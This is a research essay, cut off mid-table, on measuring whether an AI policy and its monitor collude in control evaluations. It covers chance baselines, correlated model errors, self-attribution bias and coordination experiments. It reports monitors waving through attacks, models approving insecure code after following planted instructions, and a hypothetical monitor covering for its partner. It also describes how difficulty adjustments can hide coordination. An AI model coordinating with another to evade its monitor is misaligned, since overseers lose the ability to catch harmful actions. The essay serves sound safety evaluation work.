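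Using a different language or agent did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 were pairs in which the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

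Anyone who used independence as the chance baseline would have suspected both groups of copying. The ratios of observed to expected failures, about 10 and 3.7, are not comparable with the lift for a single policy and monitor, because the totals count any overlap among 27 or 48 programs. But the ratios show that a large and highly significant excess can arise even when the programmers have not communicated.

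Some of the agents' failures were also open to dispute. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles, and in borderline cases programs that chose one reading disagreed with a reference program that used the other. A collusion evaluation can have a similar problem. If the scorers record a harmless result as a successful attack, the monitor will be right to let it pass, but the trial will count as a joint failure. If 20 of the 60 joint failures in the example were scoring errors like this, removing those trials would lower the lift from 2.0 to about 1.7.

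Researchers have also occasionally found a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller compared groups of programs written by different methods and found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, but a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Estimating it took 42 programs, far more than any real project would have. AI evaluators, by contrast, can measure both failure rates directly by running the same policy and monitor on a task many times.

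### Models with similar training

Littlewood and colleagues point out that an input's difficulty in this theory depends on how developers produce the versions, so a change in the process can make different inputs hard. AI developers use similar methods and overlapping data, so many of the same inputs will probably be hard for their models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks, and every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

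Models agreed more on their wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because the questions an accurate model gets wrong are mostly those with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistaken answer key.

These figures describe which wrong answer the models chose, not whether they tend to get the same questions wrong. The choice still matters if a monitor checks an answer by working out its own. If the policy and the monitor are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently, both are wrong on 4%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the monitor will accept a wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions, compared with 1.3% if they chose at random from three wrong answers.

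Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models judge similar models more leniently. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent, so high agreement can reflect high accuracy. To correct for this, their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and divides the remainder by its largest possible value. A pair with independent errors scores 0. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

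Nine models then judged free-text answers to several thousand exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. To check whether the similar models were just better, the researchers held accuracy constant, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

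This suggests that a monitor's miss rate depends partly on which policy it is checking, which is another reason not to use a miss rate measured elsewhere. If the miss rate is measured on the policy being evaluated, the monitor's general leniency shouldn't by itself push the joint failure rate above the baseline, because it raises both together.

Choosing a monitor from a different company may do little to prevent joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge the same statements, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

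This was partly because two of the families in the sample contained only one model. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they happened to be less accurate than average. Even without them, mixing families reduced joint acceptance by no more than about one percentage point. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

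Using a monitor from another model family reduces joint failures only slightly, because they depend on the two error rates as well as on the correlation. Suppose the policy and a monitor from the same family each accept 20% of false statements, with an error correlation of 0.36. The joint failure rate, meaning the share of false statements that both accept, is then 9.8%. Switching to a monitor from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2% if the new monitor is just as accurate. If it accepts 25% of false statements, the joint rate is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off in software, where pairing a good method with a very different but less reliable one can be worse than using the good method twice.

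### Monitors that judge their own work

Developers also ask models to check their own work, for example when a coding agent reviews a change before submitting it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judged an action more leniently when it appeared to be their own.

The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline condition, the user supplied the action in a fresh conversation. In a second condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model carried out the task and rated the result in a single response. The researchers also varied whether the action had actually been produced by the same model, another model, or a person.

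In one setting, the models had followed instructions planted in a codebase and written insecure code. They were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own work. The researchers kept only cases where the code was insecure, so every approval was a miss. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Large shifts toward higher risk ratings were five to ten times less common.

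The models overrated bad work the most. When they rated code fixes in a fresh conversation, their scores separated correct fixes from incorrect ones almost perfectly (0.99 out of 1). The figure fell to 0.92 when they rated their own fix in a later turn and 0.89 when they rated it in the same response. Letting a model reason more before answering didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. When prompts attributed insecure code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The larger effect came from showing the code in the conversation as something the model had just done.

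Developers can easily overlook this bias because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other sources. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code fixes in the two self-attributing formats, the separation stayed at 0.99. A developer who relied on that result would expect the monitor to do equally well when rating its own work, and might set the alarm threshold too leniently, which would lead to more misses than planned. However, the bias also appeared in some computer-use scenarios where none of the actions came from the model doing the rating.

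Khullar and colleagues note that moving the action into a new conversation largely avoids the bias. A monitor that runs separately from the policy already reviews actions in a separate conversation, so its bias should be much weaker, even if the two are copies of the same model. The risk is greater when a model does the work and checks it in the same conversation.

The researchers think it very unlikely that these models were scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own aims. They conclude that failures that look like collusion may not be decisive evidence of scheming. A model that judges its own work leniently doesn't need to predict what another model will do, so this bias isn't coordination, but it can produce the same pattern of undetected harm.

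Some developers publish measurements of a related tendency, *self-preference*, in which a model rates work more highly if it believes the work is its own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety testing, includes a self-preference test. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that card, the test checks whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

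A self-preference score near zero doesn't rule out self-attribution bias. The test includes a statement of who the author was, and in Khullar's experiments such statements had little effect even on models with a large bias towards work they had just done.

### Applying the evidence to a policy and a monitor

Most of these studies compared failures on the same task. The students and the coding agents all wrote the same program, and the models in the studies of correlated errors answered the same questions. Their failures were of the same kind, so a hard case made them all more likely to fail. A policy and a monitor do different tasks, so a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

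A monitor also reads the policy's output, whereas separately written programs never see each other's. On the same task, the policy may attack clumsily in one run and competently in the next, which can affect both whether the attack works and whether the monitor notices it. The two failures could then be dependent even within a single task, without any coordination. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed statements.

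The experiments by Goel and colleagues and by Khullar are closer to a collusion evaluation, because in both a model judged work that a model had produced. But the models Goel and colleagues studied were answering exam questions and had no harmful act to hide. Khullar's test of insecure code involved harmful results but left out failed attempts, so it can't show whether misses were more common when attacks succeeded.

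For these reasons, an evaluator shouldn't calculate a baseline from a correlation reported in one of these studies. With the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families, the chance rate in the 1,000-trial example would be 6.6%. That is higher than the observed 6%, so chance would appear to explain the whole excess. In the two-class version of the example, the correlation expected by chance is only about 0.12, and its sign depends on which tasks are hard for the monitor.

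## Choosing the null model that defines chance

The 60 joint failures in the 1,000-trial example are 2 times, 1.3 times or equal to the number expected by chance, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the tasks. Those assumptions make up the null model. There are at least four kinds of null model, and the table lists them in order of how much data they need, starting with the least.

| Null model | Data it needs | What remains as excess |
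|---|---|---|
| Independence over all trials | The two failure rates | Everything that links the failures, including task difficulty |
| Independence within classes of task | A class for every task, and both rates in each class | Differences in difficulty inside a class, and anything specific to the models |
| A difficulty for each task and an ability for each model | Results from many models on the same tasks | Anything that makes particular models fail on particular tasks |
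| A baseline from other pairs of models | Results from many pairings of a policy with a monitor | Whatever is peculiar to this pair |

### Independence within classes of task

In the earlier two-class example, calculating the baseline class by class raised the expected number of joint failures from 30 to 46. Evaluators could class tasks by length, subject or kind of harmful act. They should choose the classes before they see the results, because if they try enough ways of sorting the tasks, one will probably make an excess of joint failures disappear.

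Tasks within a broad class can still vary widely. Suppose the class with 50% attack success and 18% misses is a mixture of two kinds of task, with 250 trials each. On one kind, attacks succeed 70% of the time and the monitor misses 28%. On the other, the rates are 30% and 8%. The number of joint failures expected by chance is then 49 on the first kind and 6 on the second, so the class contributes 55 instead of 45, and the total rises from 46 to 56. Narrower classes would account for this variation, but each would have fewer trials, making its estimated rates less reliable.

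### A difficulty for each task and an ability for each model

*Item response theory* takes the idea further by giving every task its own difficulty. It comes from psychometrics, where researchers use it to analyse exams. The simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives the probability that model j succeeds on task i as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if ability is one unit lower, 27%. A two-parameter version multiplies the difference by the task's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Given the abilities and difficulties, the theory assumes that different models' results on a task are independent.

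A collusion evaluation needs two difficulties for each task, one for attacking and one for checking. Suppose the policy's ability is 1 and the monitor's is 2. On the first task, attacking has difficulty 0 and checking has difficulty 2, so the attack succeeds 73% of the time and the monitor misses 50% of the time. On the second task, the difficulties are swapped, and the rates are 27% and 12%. Multiplying the two rates within each task and then averaging the products gives a chance rate of about 20%. Multiplying the average rates, 50% and 31%, would give only 15.5%.

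Item response theory helps when evaluators have too few runs of each model on each task to measure success rates directly. Ten models on 200 tasks have 2,000 success rates, but the Rasch model describes them with 200 task difficulties and ten model abilities.

The saving depends on the strong assumption that a task has one difficulty for every model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them, and adds a term for how well each model suits each question. Without such a term, these differences stay in the excess.

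The estimates also depend on how the task is worded. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model separately to different language versions of the same maths questions. Questions that discriminated sharply in one language often didn't in another, and the average rank correlation between languages was only 0.10. Evaluators who reword or translate their tasks should therefore re-estimate these parameters.

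### A baseline from other pairs of models

Evaluators can also measure how often comparable pairs fail together, instead of modelling difficulty. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used a baseline of this kind for 38 models. To judge whether two models gave the same wrong answer unusually often, the researchers used the pair's own error rates and estimated from the other 36 models how often wrong answers match. This baseline accounts for questions with one very tempting wrong answer, because the other models will choose it too.

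The same paper splits any measurement on a pair of models into four parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the general level, gᵢ and gⱼ are the individual effects of each model, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. In a collusion evaluation, the evaluator would run several policies with several monitors. Suppose the suspected pair has an excess of 3.0 percentage points over the independence baseline. The policy averages an excess of 1.5 points with other monitors, the monitor averages 1.2 points with other policies, and pairs that include neither model average 0.9 points. The expected excess for the suspected pair is 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.9, or 1.8 points, which leaves 1.2 points specific to the pair.

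Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, made a similar comparison with people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy, they found that two teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who had merely received the same training were wrong together no more often than those with different training. Team membership may not have been random, so the comparison doesn't prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors.

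A pair-specific effect can also arise without collusion. If the policy and the monitor are copies of one model and every other pair combines two different models, the habits that the copies share will appear in the pair-specific part. The evaluator would need other pairs of copies for comparison.

### How far difficulty reduces the excess

Researchers call it *monoculture* when AI models agree more than they should. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much the evidence for monoculture depends on the null model. They used two sets of multiple-choice results, one with 72 models on 14,042 questions and one with 451 models on 11,994 harder questions.

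The *residual* for each answer is the actual outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the probability of a correct answer that the null model predicted. If that probability was 0.7, a correct answer has a residual of 0.3 and a wrong answer has a residual of −0.7. If two models' residuals are positively correlated, the models agree more than the null model predicts.

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues compared four null models. Two came from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, and both account for accuracy but treat all questions alike. The third was an item-response model with the same difficulty for every question. Correlations were strongly positive under all three. They shrank sharply under the fourth, which gave each question its own difficulty, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

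The second experiment gives a reason to doubt the obvious conclusion that the models mostly fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. The researchers kept the null model that accounts for question difficulty, but changed which AI models they used to fit it. When they used only OpenAI's models, the residual correlations were little more than noise, even though these models probably have similar designs and training. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

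The researchers then repeated the test with 57 small models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. When the researchers fitted the forests alone, the forests seemed uncorrelated. Their correlations emerged only after the researchers added models of other types, and finally 25 artificial ones whose errors were independent by construction.

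Item response theory infers a question's difficulty from how often models fail it. If the models in the sample are all alike, a question they all get wrong looks very hard and one they all get right looks very easy. If they are all random forests, for example, the estimate measures difficulty for random forests and already includes whatever the forests have in common. Shared error is therefore hardest to detect in a sample where all the models share it. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, a 2026 study of 24 models, found a similar dependence on the sample, because the excess structure on one set of questions depended on two pairs of closely related models.

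Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement. For two models, four hidden types of question are enough: those that both get right, those that both get wrong, those that only the first gets right, and those that only the second gets right. Within each type the outcome is certain, so no correlation is left. They saw the same tendency in real data, where the residual correlations approached zero as they gave each model a larger number of separate abilities.

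A null model that fits better therefore may not define chance better. Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide on theoretical grounds what the null model should be allowed to explain, then check whether the result holds under every reasonable choice. In their larger set of results, for example, allowing each evaluated model two abilities instead of one split the models into two clusters. These clusters seemed to reflect who had built the models and how, and didn't correspond to skill in particular subjects. Using a null model with two abilities would have made that common origin part of chance, so the researchers rejected it and concluded that some monoculture was present.

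The results for the smaller set did not establish whether the models shared little beyond difficulty or were too similar for the method to reveal what else they shared.

### The within-class shuffle

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

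To find out how much of this came from difficulty, Kohli used a shuffle:

1. He recorded each model's result on each pair of sentences as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
2. He grouped the pairs by how much the 100 people had disagreed about the label, as a measure of difficulty.
3. Within each group, he randomly reassigned each model's errors to different pairs of sentences, separately for every model. Each model kept the same number of errors in each group, but any tendency for two models to fail on the same pair was gone.
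4. He calculated the average correlation again.
5. He repeated the shuffle 10,000 times.

The shuffled correlation averaged 0.060, about 15% of the observed 0.391. This is the correlation expected if the models share only a tendency to make more errors in the harder groups. None of the 10,000 shuffles came near the observed correlation.

The same procedure works for a policy and a monitor. The evaluator keeps the attack results in place, shuffles the monitor's verdicts among trials within each class, and counts the joint failures. In the two-class example, the shuffled counts would average 46, and about 95% of them would fall between 37 and 55. The observed 60 would be unusual, so the classes don't fully explain it. The shuffle implements the second null model and has the same weakness, since the excess still includes the effect of any differences in difficulty within a class.

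Kohli also measured how much the shared errors lowered the accuracy of the majority vote. He simulated nine models that voted independently but had the same error patterns as the real ones, including their different error rates on easy and hard pairs of sentences. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real majority 72%, a gap of 22 percentage points. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the gap to shared difficulty when he sorts the pairs of sentences into three groups, and 13.5% when he uses ten.

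Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains less than half of the gap. But the explained share doubled with finer groups, so three groups were too coarse. Human disagreement may also be a poor guide to what language models find hard.

The errors suggest that it is. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. In about half of the 51, the typical mistake was to label the pair a contradiction when most people did not. Five of the 51 were among the third of pairs on which people disagreed least. Some of the others may be matters of opinion rather than errors, since on 22 of the 51 pairs no label had the support of half of the people.

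### Why both results can be right

Kohli grouped questions by how hard people find them, while Jo and colleagues based difficulty on how hard the models find them. If a question is easy for people but hard for language models, Kohli's method groups it with the easy questions, so when all nine models get it wrong, the shared failure counts toward the excess over chance. Jo and colleagues' method would rate the same question as difficult, and the shared failure would be no more than expected.

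The two studies also used different questions and models, but their findings don't necessarily conflict. Kohli found that models share many errors that human disagreement doesn't predict. Jo and colleagues found that a single difficulty for each question, learned from the models themselves, can account for much of the agreement. Both would be true if language models shared many blind spots that people lack. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports more evidence of such blind spots on the same kind of task. Its 32 models were still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes, by the measure that gave Kohli about two from nine models.

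A collusion evaluation should count a blind spot common to all language models as chance, because models can share it without coordinating. This is a reason to prefer estimating item difficulty from models' results. An evaluator who used only human ratings would find a large excess of joint failures among Kohli's nine models, even though they answered separately and had no common aim.

### Three copies of one model

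Estimating difficulty from other models still leaves out the errors that only copies of one model share. Beaumaster and Schrater measured how common these errors can be using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for interpreting a hint. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and tried to identify each player's convention. The researchers took several separate answers from each model and counted how often three copies were all wrong about the same player.

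| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Observed rate divided by rate expected from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.9% | 5.0% | 17.8% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.3% | 3.4% | 15.7% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.8% | 2.2% | 16.4% | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.3% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 16.2% | 1.66 |

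Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence predicts. Beaumaster and Schrater then fitted an item-response model that gave each player in the game a difficulty and each language model an accuracy. Across the five language models, the item-response model alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. For Opus 5.5, joint errors occurred at 18.6 times the independent rate. Difficulty accounts for a factor of 11.2, leaving a factor of 1.66.

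The remainder was within the range expected by chance for GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, and increased with accuracy among the other three models. It disappeared when the three observers were different models. But a team drawn from the four Claude models was still wrong together about seven times as often as it would be if their errors were independent, because the same players were hard for the different models to read.

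These results concern three copies making the same judgement, so neither 11.2 nor 1.66 is a suitable allowance for a policy and a monitor. The study does show that a sizeable excess can remain after adjusting for difficulty, even without coordination. The copies answered separately, but they shared at least one simple habit. When a player had received no hints, and there was no basis for choosing, most answers named whichever convention the prompt listed first.

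The remainder could also be an underestimate, because four of the five models were Claude models and the estimated difficulties may already include some of what those four have in common. The result still held when the researchers left out any one model.

### Groups of more than two models

In evaluations with several monitors, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is independent. If the three are fully independent, all of them are wrong in one case in eight. But all three could also be wrong in one case in four, or never, with every pair still independent.

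Chen's paper *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found a gap of this kind in real results. All 67 language models in one test were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while statistical models with correctly estimated pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The likely cause is a small number of problems that every language model gets wrong, which pairwise correlations understate. There was no gap for two language models, and it widened as Chen added more. The pairwise calculation is therefore enough for one policy and one monitor, but an evaluator using several monitors should count how often all of them miss the same successful attack.

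### The risk of adjusting too much

A more demanding null model can help prevent false alarms, but it can also hide coordination. If the evaluator estimates task difficulty from the suspected models' own failures, the tasks on which they coordinate will look hard.

Suppose the 1,000 trials are ten runs each of 100 tasks, and the models coordinate on ten of the tasks. In those 100 trials, the attack succeeds 80 times and the monitor misses 64. In the other 900, the attack succeeds 220 times and the monitor misses 36. Within each group, all tasks have the same success and miss rates, and the failures are independent. The expected number of joint failures is 51.2 on the first ten tasks and 8.8 on the rest, for a total of 60. This equals the number observed, so the excess is zero. The models coordinated by having the monitor become lenient on tasks where the policy's attacks would work, but the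 adjustment counts that leniency as task difficulty.

Very small classes cause a second, arithmetical problem. If every task has one run, each task's success and miss rates are either 0 or 1, and their product is 1 only if that run was a joint failure. The expected count then always equals the observed count. More runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. When an evaluator estimates both rates from the same r runs of a task, one in r of the products behind the baseline pairs an attack result with the monitor's verdict on the same run. On average, the estimated excess within tasks is then (1 − 1/r) of the true excess, which is half of it with two runs and 90% with ten. Evaluators can remove this bias by pairing each run's attack result only with the monitor's verdicts on other runs of the same task. That wouldn't help with the ten tasks above, where the coordination changed the rates themselves.

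The usual reply is to estimate difficulty from models that could not have coordinated with the suspected pair, by having other policies attempt the same attacks and other monitors read the suspected policy's work. If those policies succeed and those monitors miss attacks about as often on the ten tasks as on the other 90, the expected count returns to about 30, which again leaves an excess of 30.

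Estimating difficulty from other models is probably the best available approach, but a task that is ordinary for them may be hard for both the policy and the monitor. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) collected rough numerical estimates from 15 small models and compared their errors question by question. Errors correlated at 0.91 on average between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.59 between answers from different models. Difficulty estimated from other models therefore captures only part of what makes a particular model fail. The rest stays in the excess, where it looks the same as coordination. The problem is worst when the policy and the monitor are copies of the same model, as Opus 5.5's remainder of 1.66 suggests.

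Outside models closely related to the suspected pair share more of its blind spots, but they may also share a tendency to coordinate, in which case the baseline would again count coordination as task difficulty. Very different models avoid that risk but leave more innocent shared error in the excess over chance. The outside models' ability also matters, because monitors that catch every attack, or miss every attack, provide no information about which tasks are harder to check.

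An evaluator can calculate the baseline twice, once with task difficulties estimated from the suspected models and once with difficulties estimated from other models. If joint failures exceed both baselines, the excess is hard to attribute to difficulty. If they exceed only the baseline based on other models, the cause could be coordination on particular tasks or a blind spot that only the two suspected models share. Distinguishing these causes requires trials in which the same two models do the same tasks without a motive or the means to coordinate.

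## Control conditions that separate coordination from shared habits

Two models can fail together more often than every reasonable baseline predicts and still not be coordinating. A better formula can't settle the matter, and neither can more trials of the same kind. The argument has four steps:

1. A baseline calculated from one condition uses only what the evaluators recorded in that condition, which is the attack result and the monitor's verdict in each trial.
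2. If two explanations predict the same records, no calculation from those records can favour one over the other.
3. For any pattern of results that coordination could produce, some set of shared blind spots would produce the same pattern.
4. Therefore, no baseline calculated from one condition can identify coordination.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. In the earlier evaluation, the models coordinated on ten of the 100 tasks, but the same results could arise without coordination if those tasks involved a kind of flaw that similar training had made the policy likely to produce and the monitor likely to miss. Both explanations can predict the same number of successes, misses and joint failures on every task. Running 10,000 trials would give the evaluator more precise numbers but wouldn't help distinguish the explanations.

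Copies of one model share strange habits, like the copies in the Hanabi study that named whichever convention the prompt listed first, so an evaluator can reject a shared blind spot as too strange only in extreme cases. To dismiss one as implausibly large, the evaluator needs to know how often these two models fail together when they aren't coordinating, which requires a second condition.

The argument applies only to counts. A message in which two models agree to deceive their overseers would be direct evidence.

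### Changing the opportunity

If the evaluator removes the models' common aim or their chance to act on it, coordination should weaken or stop, but a shared blind spot should stay the same because it comes from training.

An evaluator can run the same models on the same tasks with and without an opportunity to coordinate, assigning runs to the two conditions at random. In the control condition, the evaluator could, for instance, give both models an honest goal or close a private channel between them. If the joint failure rate is higher when the models have the opportunity to coordinate, a blind spot equally present in both conditions can't explain the difference.

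### Pick, guess and coordinate

Economists have run experiments of this kind for decades. They ask people who can't communicate to choose the same option, and study which options stand out enough for both to choose them, called *focal points*. For example, people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100.

Matching answers don't show that anyone was trying to match, because two people may simply like the same option. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, therefore compared people who were trying to match with people who were merely picking. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, added a third instruction, which gives three conditions:

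- *Pick*: choose any option.
- *Guess*: predict which option a partner will choose.
- *Coordinate*: choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match.

The *coordination index* is the probability that two randomly chosen players chose the same option. If n people play and mⱼ of them choose option j, it is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten people choose among five options, and the options get 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0 choices. The index is (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or about 0.31. Researchers often multiply it by the number of options, which gives 1.56 here. On this normalised scale, people who choose at random score 1 on average.

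In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The table shows average normalised scores for the people and for two families of models.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam questions** | | | |
| People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
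| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham questions** | | | |
| People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

When people were asked only to pick, they matched only slightly more often than chance. The models matched at about twice the chance rate, even though the pick instruction doesn't mention a partner.

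Most of the models' matching came from shared habits. Going from pick to coordinate raised the Llama models' scores by 0.22 in Amsterdam and 0.29 in Nottingham, and the Qwen models' scores by 0.15 in both cities, compared with 0.73 and 0.98 for people. An evaluator who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the Llama models coordinate better than people.

Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first option in the list, and often explained that another model would probably do the same. A model can therefore choose that option out of habit or because it predicts its partner will too, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

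The guess instruction separates the two parts of coordination, because a player who guesses has an expectation about the partner but no common aim. People in Nottingham matched almost as well when guessing as when coordinating, while people in Amsterdam did much better when coordinating. Bardsley and colleagues reached different conclusions from their two experiments. One supported the theory that each player predicts what others are naturally inclined to choose, and the other supported *team reasoning*, in which players look for a rule that would work if both followed it.

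### Separating similarity from the response to incentives

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) names the two sources of matching. *Primary monoculture* is how similar models' choices are when they have no reason to match, and *strategic monoculture* is the change in that similarity when they do. The researchers asked 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, 50 times each under three instructions: pick, coordinate and diverge. The diverge instruction rewarded the models for giving different answers. About 300 people answered the same questions.

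| Share of pairs giving the same answer | Pick | Coordinate | Diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model, average | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models, average | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of Gemma3-27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

The models responded to the incentives, often by changing their answers. When they had to name a positive number, for example, 1 made up 6% of the answers under pick and 79% under coordinate.

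Gemma3-27B's copies matched more often than any other model's when told to coordinate, but they matched just as often with no incentive and when matching meant losing the reward. An evaluator who ran only the coordinate condition would mistake it for the best coordinator of the 16 models. Three other models matched slightly less often when told to coordinate than when told to pick.

The models' written reasoning changed much more than their choices. From the pick condition to the coordinate condition, the share of reasoning texts that discussed what a partner would choose, or which answer was uniquely obvious, rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement between copies rose by 14 points. Reading the reasoning can show that a model is thinking about its partner, but not how much this affects the result.

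### Crossing policies with monitors

The earlier baseline from other pairs came from running several policies with several monitors. In a full *crossed design*, all the policies attempt the same tasks and every monitor judges every policy's work. In the condition with no opportunity to coordinate, all the monitors can read the same finished work, so attack success is the same for each monitor and only their judgements can differ.

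The joint failure rate for one policy, one monitor and one task can then be written as

log(joint failure rate) = task effect + policy effect + monitor effect + pairing effect

The task effect accounts for tasks on which every pair tends to fail. The pairing effect, as before, is what remains for this policy with this monitor after accounting for each model's general tendencies.

The logarithm matters because independent rates multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. In the invented example below, model A serves as both a policy and a monitor, B is another policy, and C is another monitor. All failures are independent.

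| Joint failure rate | Monitor A (misses 20%) | Monitor C (misses 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy A (succeeds in 60%)** | 12% | 6% |
| **Policy B (succeeds in 30%)** | 6% | 3% |

If the effects were added without logarithms, the other three cells would predict 6 + 6 − 3, or 9%, for policy A with monitor A. The actual 12% would look like a pairing effect of three percentage points, although nothing links the two models. With logarithms, the prediction is 6 × 6/3, or 12%, and the pairing effect is zero. (The earlier split of an excess into model and pair effects didn't need logarithms, because the product of the two rates had already been subtracted.)

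Now suppose monitor A still misses 20% of policy B's attacks but misses 30% of policy A's, because it judges its own model's work more leniently. Policy A and monitor A then fail together in 18% of trials, 1.5 times the prediction. Self-attribution bias could cause this without any coordination, but a monitor deliberately covering for its partner could produce the same 18%.

The independence baseline would miss both kinds of leniency, because this pair's own miss rate already includes them. The crossed design is better at detecting when a monitor is lenient towards one particular policy, but it can't show why.

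### The difference of differences

Combining the crossed design with the change of opportunity removes much of this ambiguity. The evaluator measures how much the suspected pair's joint failure rate changes when coordination becomes possible, then subtracts the same change for a *mixed pair*, such as the suspected policy with an unrelated monitor. Economists use the same method to study the effects of policies and call it difference in differences. In symbols,

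difference of differences = (S₁ − S₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

where S is the suspected pair's joint failure rate, M is the mixed pair's, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the conditions with and without the opportunity. The numbers below are again invented.

| | No opportunity | Opportunity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspected pair** | 6% | 10% | +4 points |
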